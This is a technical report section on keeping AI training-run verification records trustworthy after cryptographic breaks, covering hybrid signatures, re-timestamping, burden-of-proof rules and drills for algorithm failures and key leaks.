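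The adjustment should probably differ by algorithm. Green expects ciphers like AES to hold up well because their designers made them messy, with little structure for an attacker to exploit. Public-key schemes need mathematical structure to work, and he thinks too few people have studied the handful of known ones. The results of 2026 fit this pattern so far. None weakened the full AES cipher, and the two most important findings both exploited the algebra in structured lattices. SHA-256 is closer in design to AES than to a lattice scheme, so an archive that relies on it for hashes and time stamps has less reason to revise its plans than a chip maker that relies only on ML-DSA.

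The public date of a break may also be later than the date when forgery became possible. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and it consulted academics and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners before publishing on 28 July. It held the lattice papers for at least two weeks. These delays harmed nobody because the attacks were impractical or the scheme was not in use. If an attack had been practical against a signature scheme in use, everyone who had seen the draft could have forged records before publication. An auditor in 2046 would need to know when the first lab found the attack, and the lab might have no dated evidence of it.

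Archivists could learn a lot from failed attacks, but these rarely appear in print. CIRG asked AI companies to publish which systems they tried to break, which ones they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. If a lab spends a month and a million dollars attacking SHA-256, makes no progress and publishes the attempt, everyone who relies on an old SHA-256 hash has a reason to trust it a little more.

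## Audit and migration practice after a sudden break

In late 2026, governments and cryptographers gave advice mostly about systems in use. They recommended finding the old algorithms, replacing them and buying equipment whose algorithms can be replaced again. A body that keeps training records also has to protect what the old algorithms have already signed. Little published guidance covers this, so the body has to work out most of its procedure from how time stamps, commitments and logs behave.

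### What the published guidance covers

The NSA's advisory of 2 December has six steps, according to iTnews. It tells organisations to first inventory where they use cryptography, then set up new post-quantum roots of trust, and then issue new certificates and re-sign software and firmware. It also tells them to install vendors' updates, and to isolate and monitor any system they can't upgrade. Infosecurity Magazine reports similar advice from CIRG, the panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice papers. CIRG recommends the highest security level each application can support, and hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics.

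A vendor can sign its software again because it still has the correct version and can vouch for it, but nobody can do this for a chip's report from 2026. By 2040 the chip may be scrap, and if it still works, a new signature would show only that someone gave the chip the report that year. An old record needs a new time stamp instead, and the Evidence Record Syntax of 2007 is the published guidance that best fits this case.

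| When | What the archive does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Lists the algorithms, keys and certificates behind every record | Published (NSA) |
| Before | Uses two signature schemes with different mathematics | Published (CIRG), for systems in general |
| Before | Gives rival parties full copies of the log | Inferred from how log witnesses work |
| Before | Rehearses replacing an algorithm | Inferred from advice on agility |
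| During | Fixes the last log state that all parties trust | Inferred |
| During | Stops accepting new signatures under the broken algorithm | Published (NIST's rules on disallowed algorithms) |
| During | Stamps old records again | Published (Evidence Record Syntax); the order is inferred |
| After | Sorts records by date and assigns the burden of proof | Inferred, with a partial precedent in EU law |

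### Preparing the archive

For each record, the inventory should give the signature scheme, the hash function, the key length, the chip's maker, the certificate chain and the date of the earliest trusted time stamp. It should also name the software that generated the key, because a flaw like Debian's affects only some programs. The aim is to list within minutes every record that depends on a given algorithm or maker. Replacing an algorithm can otherwise take years because, according to the security company QuSecure, quoted in MeriTalk, applications and devices often come with their own cryptography and someone has to update each one separately.

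At 10 kilobytes each, the example run's 1.8 million reports take up 18 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Both states can keep a full copy, along with the checkpoint hashes, and a third country can keep another for outsiders who trust neither state.

Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler told MeriTalk that a measure of readiness is how quickly an organisation can respond when the recommended algorithms change. An archive can test this once a year by picking an algorithm at random, declaring it broken without warning and timing how long staff take to protect the log with a different one. Estonia needed about ten weeks to prepare its cards for new keys in 2017, even though the cards already supported another algorithm.

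### How much a second signature helps

To forge a hybrid signature, someone has to break both of its schemes. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone breaks ML-DSA by 2046 and a 5 percent chance that someone breaks the hash-based SLH-DSA. These are guesses for illustration. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent.

They may not be independent. Let c be the chance of a single event that breaks both schemes, such as a flaw in a software library they share. The chance that both fail is then

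c + (1 − c) · a · b,

where a and b are the chances that each scheme fails for its own reasons. To keep the totals at 20 and 5 percent, a is (0.20 − c) / (1 − c) and b is (0.05 − c) / (1 − c). With c at 3 percent, the result is 3.4 percent.

| Signature on the report | Shared risk | Chance that forgery is possible by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA alone | – | 20% |
| SLH-DSA alone | – | 5% |
| ML-DSA and SLH-DSA | None | 1% |
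| ML-DSA and SLH-DSA | 3% | 3.4% |
| ML-DSA and another lattice scheme, also at 20% | 18% | 18% |
| ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, with both keys in one chip | 10% chance of key theft | 10.9% |

Under these assumptions, SLH-DSA alone is much safer than a hybrid of two lattice schemes. Adding ML-DSA to SLH-DSA helps a lot only if the shared risk is small, so the designers should remove shared parts where they can. ML-DSA always uses SHAKE, a hash function from the SHA-3 family, but SLH-DSA also comes in a version based on SHA-2. With that version, an attack on SHAKE would not break the SLH-DSA signature. The designers should also keep the two keys in separate devices.

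The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) argues for hybrids mainly because software fails. The reference software for Kyber went through three rounds of emergency patches against timing attacks, which infer a key from how long a calculation takes. The post also describes steady, small improvements in lattice attacks. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking one 256-dimensional scheme would take about 2^150 operations, and later attacks need far fewer.

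Bernstein wrote this during a dispute over an internet standard that would use ML-KEM alone. He defends a hybrid that adds an elliptic-curve layer. For a record that has to last until 2046, a hash-based scheme is a better second layer, because the elliptic-curve one becomes useless once a quantum computer can break elliptic curves.

The usual objection to hybrids is that more code means more mistakes. An especially bad mistake would be to accept a report when either signature is valid, because a forger would then need to break only one scheme. The 1 percent risk in the independent case would become 1 − 0.80 × 0.95, or 24 percent, which is worse than using either scheme alone. A rehearsal should therefore include reports with one valid signature and one invalid one, which the software must reject.

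### The first day

The most urgent task is to record the last state of the log that all parties trust. The root of the hash tree identifies that state in 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal characters, so officials on both sides can read it to each other over the telephone, sign it on paper and have it time-stamped under an algorithm that still works. If the parties have countersigned the root every hour, a forger can insert entries only into the last hour of the log. In the example run, about 833 reports arrive each hour.

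The archive then stops accepting new signatures under the broken algorithm as proof, but it should keep collecting them because chips in service cannot change their keys within a day. Their reports are still useful as unsigned claims that inspectors can check, and a gap in the log would be harder to explain later.

If only a signature scheme has failed, a new timestamp on the root hash is enough. If a hash function is weakening, the archive has to reread every file to hash it with a new function, so the order matters. Reports, logs and training settings come first because they are small and enough to settle most disputes. The first and last checkpoints come next, then a random tenth of the other checkpoints, then the rest.

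### Renewing records that the verifier cannot read

The verifier usually holds only hashes of the checkpoints, so it can't compute the new hashes itself. The prover has to make a new commitment to each file, and the verifier has to check whether it covers the same data as the old one.

Renewing early enough solves part of this problem, provided the treaty requires any file revealed in 2046 to match both commitments. A prover that secretly recommitted to a different file in 2039 could not then open its own record.

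But the verifier would discover this only in 2046, when the engineers have retired and the prover can blame a damaged disk. A check at renewal exposes missing or altered files while someone can still explain them. The check must happen before second preimages become feasible.

An archive of 1,000 checkpoints of 2 terabytes each holds 2 petabytes. At 1 gigabyte a second, one processor core would need about 23 days to hash it once. A renewal check has to compute both the old and the new hash, which would take about 46 core-days. A 64-core server could finish in about 17 hours if the drives supplied 32 gigabytes a second. Reading the files from tape would probably take longer than hashing them.

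Cankaya proposes a joint secure facility, a sealed room for repeating computations. It could also be used to replace old hashes with new ones, although he doesn't discuss this use. The prover would bring in the files, and the prover, the verifier and a third party would each use their own computer to calculate each file's old hash, compare it with the verifier's list and calculate the new hash. Since each file and its salt have only one correct hash, the verifier couldn't use its computer to hide a message in the result. The verifier could still leak one bit by making its computer fail on purpose, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a maximum rate of faults.

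The prover will dislike passing its whole archive through a rival's computer, but sampling reduces the exposure. Checking a random 100 of the 1,000 new commitments cuts the work to less than five core-days. If 30 of the 1,000 are false, the sample has a 96 percent chance of including at least one.

The prover could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that one hidden file matches both commitments, without bringing the file to any shared machine. For SHA-256, this takes a lot of computation. A typical proof needs about 25,000 constraints for each 64-byte block, and the zero-knowledge blueprint of June 2026 assumes that a GPU handles roughly a million constraints a second. Proving the old hash of a single 2-terabyte checkpoint would then take about 25 GPU-years. Proving all 1,000 would occupy the example run's 20,000 chips for about 15 months.

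This becomes practical if the prover hashed each checkpoint in 2026 as a tree of 1-megabyte pieces. Proving one piece takes at least six and a half minutes on one GPU, so proving 3,000 random pieces takes about two weeks. This sample would reveal a change to 0.1 percent of the pieces with 95 percent probability. A smaller change could go undetected, which matters little for a checkpoint but a great deal for a settings file, so the prover should prove small files in full.

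**Two unrelated hashes from the start.** The least demanding method is to commit to every file in 2026 with both SHA-256 and SHA-3, using separate salts. If SHA-256 fails, the SHA-3 commitment still binds the prover, and no facility or proof is needed. The second hash takes another 23 core-days, spread over the whole run. The verifier can't tell whether both hashes cover the same file, but a prover that submitted a mismatched pair could never open it.

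Using two hashes together adds less strength than it appears to. Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that finding a collision in a combination of two such functions takes little more work than finding one in the stronger of them. The benefit is that the archive stays protected if one function fails. It then relies on a single hash and should arrange a proper renewal, but it can do so over months instead of days.

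### Sorting the records and assigning the burden of proof

After a break, the archive sorts its records by the earliest date at which it can still prove each one existed. Some people will have known of the attack before it was announced publicly, so the parties could agree in advance on a margin of, say, two years before the announcement.

| Earliest date the archive can prove | Status | Who has to bring further evidence |
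|---|---|---|
| More than two years before the announcement | Presumed genuine | Whoever disputes the record |
| Within the two years before it | In doubt | Whoever relies on the record, unless both sides held copies at the time |
| After the announcement, or no date | The signature carries no weight | Whoever relies on the record |

An undated record can still count against the party that kept it. The prover had no reason to forge a report of its own undeclared run, so a report found in its archive is useful evidence. The same report from the verifier's files proves little, because the verifier could have forged it. Courts similarly allow a party's own admissions to be used against it.

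How much doubt to accept is a political question. According to War on the Rocks, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The figures reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept and did not come from seismologists. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. The parties to an AI treaty could set their own limit before any break occurs, for example by allowing the verifier extra inspections whenever more than 5 percent of a run's chip-hours are in doubt.

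They also need a way to deal with honest errors. Cankaya warns that a failed hash does not show whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but excusing them all would make cheating safe. He proposes a fixed sequence of increasingly intrusive disclosures that must end in a finding of error or of malice, but he leaves its details open.

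### ML-DSA fails overnight

Suppose someone publishes a program in March 2031 that forges ML-DSA signatures on an ordinary computer. The archive's time stamps from 2026 use ML-DSA. The H100 chips signed their reports with elliptic-curve keys, which no quantum computer can break yet.

Within an hour, the two states compare the latest root and have it stamped under SLH-DSA. The lattice attack of 2026 did not affect SLH-DSA, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*. SHA-256 is still secure, so nobody has to reread the checkpoints.

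The 1.8 million chip reports remain trustworthy even if the archive has no other stamp from 2026. Someone who can forge a 2026 time stamp still can't forge the chips' signatures, and the new stamp proves that the reports existed before a quantum computer could have forged those signatures. The exception is a prover that has extracted keys from its chips, which could still forge reports.

The logs and checkpoint hashes are more vulnerable to forgery because the prover signed many of them itself. It could sign a different set today and attach a forged timestamp from 2026. The verifier can reject the replacements if it received the originals in 2026. To do the same, an outsider who trusts neither state would need a second timestamp under another algorithm or a printed copy of the root.

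After an attack breaks ML-DSA, the verifier can no longer trust the responses to live challenges that newer chips sign with it. If the chips also have a hash-based key, the verifier switches to that. Otherwise it has to rely on seals and inspectors until the maker supplies new firmware. The prover should also stop sending checkpoints under ML-KEM until someone establishes whether the attack works on that scheme too, since both rely on structured lattices.

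### One maker's attestation keys leak

In 2034 a file appears online with the attestation keys of every chip that one maker produced in 2025 and 2026, including all 20,000 chips in the example run. No algorithm has failed, but the factory had generated the keys outside the chips and kept copies.

The chip maker will want to revoke all the keys at once, which is right for live checks. For the archive, the revocation notice should also state the date from which the keys are suspect. Revocation lists have a field for this, the invalidity date, and without it software may reject every report the chips ever signed. But if a thief could have copied the key file in the factory, the suspect period begins before the training run did, so time stamps from 2026 can't show that a report was signed before the keys became suspect.

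The dated list still rules out later additions, but the prover may have had the keys during the run. If so, it could have answered the verifier's challenges from an ordinary computer while the chips did other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that whoever has a chip's key can also fake its location.

If inspectors counted the chips, the auditor can still rely on that number because it doesn't depend on any key. The running time and the rate of computation need support from another source. If each of the 2,500 servers also had a signing module from another maker, the auditor can use that module's log. If all the signatures trace back to the leaked keys, the auditor has only the physical evidence.

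### Four days of rumour

On a Friday, 40 days into the run, people online start claiming that an AI company has broken the signature scheme in the chips. Nobody confirms or denies it until Monday night, much as with the RSA rumour of November 2026.

If the verifier rejects all reports until then, it loses 80,000 of them, or 4.4 percent of the run. A prover that wanted four unwatched days could start such a rumour. The verifier should therefore keep accepting reports and take only cheap, easily reversed steps. On Friday it has the root stamped under an unrelated algorithm, and both sides start countersigning hourly instead of daily. Inspectors make unannounced visits over the weekend. If the rumour concerns the hash function, six cores can rehash the whole 2-petabyte archive in the four days.

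A treaty could shorten the uncertainty by naming cryptographers on both sides and requiring AI companies to tell them which algorithms an unpublished result affects. In November, even American legislators were poorly informed. Two members of Congress were still asking for a classified briefing hours before the papers came out, according to MeriTalk.

Other such scares have lasted longer than four days. SoylentNews describes a 2023 paper that claimed to put RSA within reach of quantum computers. It took several weeks for most people to learn that the paper relied on a method critics had already refuted. In 2024 a newspaper reported a Chinese attack on "military-grade encryption" without linking to the research, and the alarm lasted about three weeks.

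Some rumours are never confirmed or refuted. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the NSA's December advisory mentioned discoveries by unnamed AI companies. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter suggests that either a laboratory has found a faster attack on RSA or elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer, or the agency is broadly worried about the lattice result. A hash-based time stamp protects an archive's records in both cases, so its operators don't need to know which explanation is right.

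### The risks of cryptographic agility

All three drills assume that the archive can change algorithms quickly. Cryptographic agility, the ability to do this without rebuilding the system, is now standard advice. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Advancing a Coordinated Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) encourages it for the financial sector but expressly sets no guidance or regulatory expectations.

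A system that accepts several algorithms is open to a downgrade attack, in which an attacker makes it use an old, weak algorithm that it still supports. iTnews reports that the NSA warns against leaving old settings on after an update, and the makers of Flame succeeded because Microsoft's software still accepted MD5. An archive can't delete its old algorithms because it has to check old signatures, but it can give each algorithm an end date and accept a signature that uses it only with a trusted time stamp from before that date. The software should take the date from the time stamp, never from the record itself.

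Flexibility also makes testing harder. Three signature schemes, three hash functions and two file formats give 18 combinations, and mistakes go unnoticed in the rarely used ones. A safer design offers two or three fixed sets of algorithms, each with a version number, and replaces a whole set at a time.

In a chip or network tap, the mechanism that installs a new algorithm can also install a backdoor. For this reason, Cankaya wants the logic in his taps to be impossible to reprogram. Inspectors can replace such a tap with a new one, which is slower than a software update but lets both sides examine the change. Where updates are unavoidable, the device should require both states to sign each one. Either state should be able to demand an extra signature under another algorithm, but neither should be able to switch off an algorithm without the other's consent, because that would let it interrupt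 the record at will.

### Evidence that needs no signature

If the signatures fail and no trusted time stamp helps, an auditor can still repeat part of the training. At $2 per chip-hour, repeating one hour of the example run costs $40,000, so 20 random hours cost $800,000, or about 1 percent of the original run. If a tenth of the hours were false, repeating 20 would have an 88 percent chance of exposing at least one.

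Repeating a computation exactly requires details that archivists may not think to keep. Cankaya lists the chip model, the exact weights, the way the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. His list is mainly for models that serve users, and repeating a training run would also require the order of the data and the random seeds. The auditor doesn't need working H100s, because software can imitate their rounding, although Cankaya's program for this is still a proof of concept.

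Repetition shows that the files fit together, but not when someone made them. This weakness grows over time as computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, an $86 million run from 2026 will cost about $340,000 in 2046. A forger could then carry out a real but smaller training run and present its transcript as twenty years old, and only a dated hash can rule this out.

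Electricity records are harder to invent afterwards because the power company has them too. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the declared run would use 60 gigawatt-hours. Another 12,200 chips at the same site, or another 55 days, would add 37 gigawatt-hours, which an auditor would be very unlikely to miss. A higher effective rate on the same chips would change power use much less, since a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of power. An auditor can also learn little from power readings about the kind of work the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes classifying workloads from power use as difficult when a state is trying to hide them.

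Purchase records help for a similar reason. The seller, the shipper, the customs office and the tax authority each have their own record of a sale, and a prover would have to alter all of them. But these records miss smuggled chips and don't show how chips are used. Usage ledgers could supply the missing information about use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the chip-hours, user, time and purpose of every job, publish totals about every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. For a company with 500,000 chips, that is 30,000 chips, enough to hide the entire example run.

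Inspection reports and interviews don't depend on cryptography if the inspectors wrote them at the time and both sides kept signed paper copies. An inspector's count from 2026 can settle whether a known building held 20,000 chips or 32,200, but it can't cover a building that nobody visited.

Paper is also the simplest backup for the log. The daily roots for 90 days, each under both SHA-256 and SHA-3, fill about four pages. Officials from both states can sign every page and deposit copies in several countries, and a newspaper can print the final root. Printing all 1.8 million report hashes would take about 36,000 pages and add nothing, because anyone with the electronic files can recompute the roots. If those files are lost, the printed roots show only that something existed.
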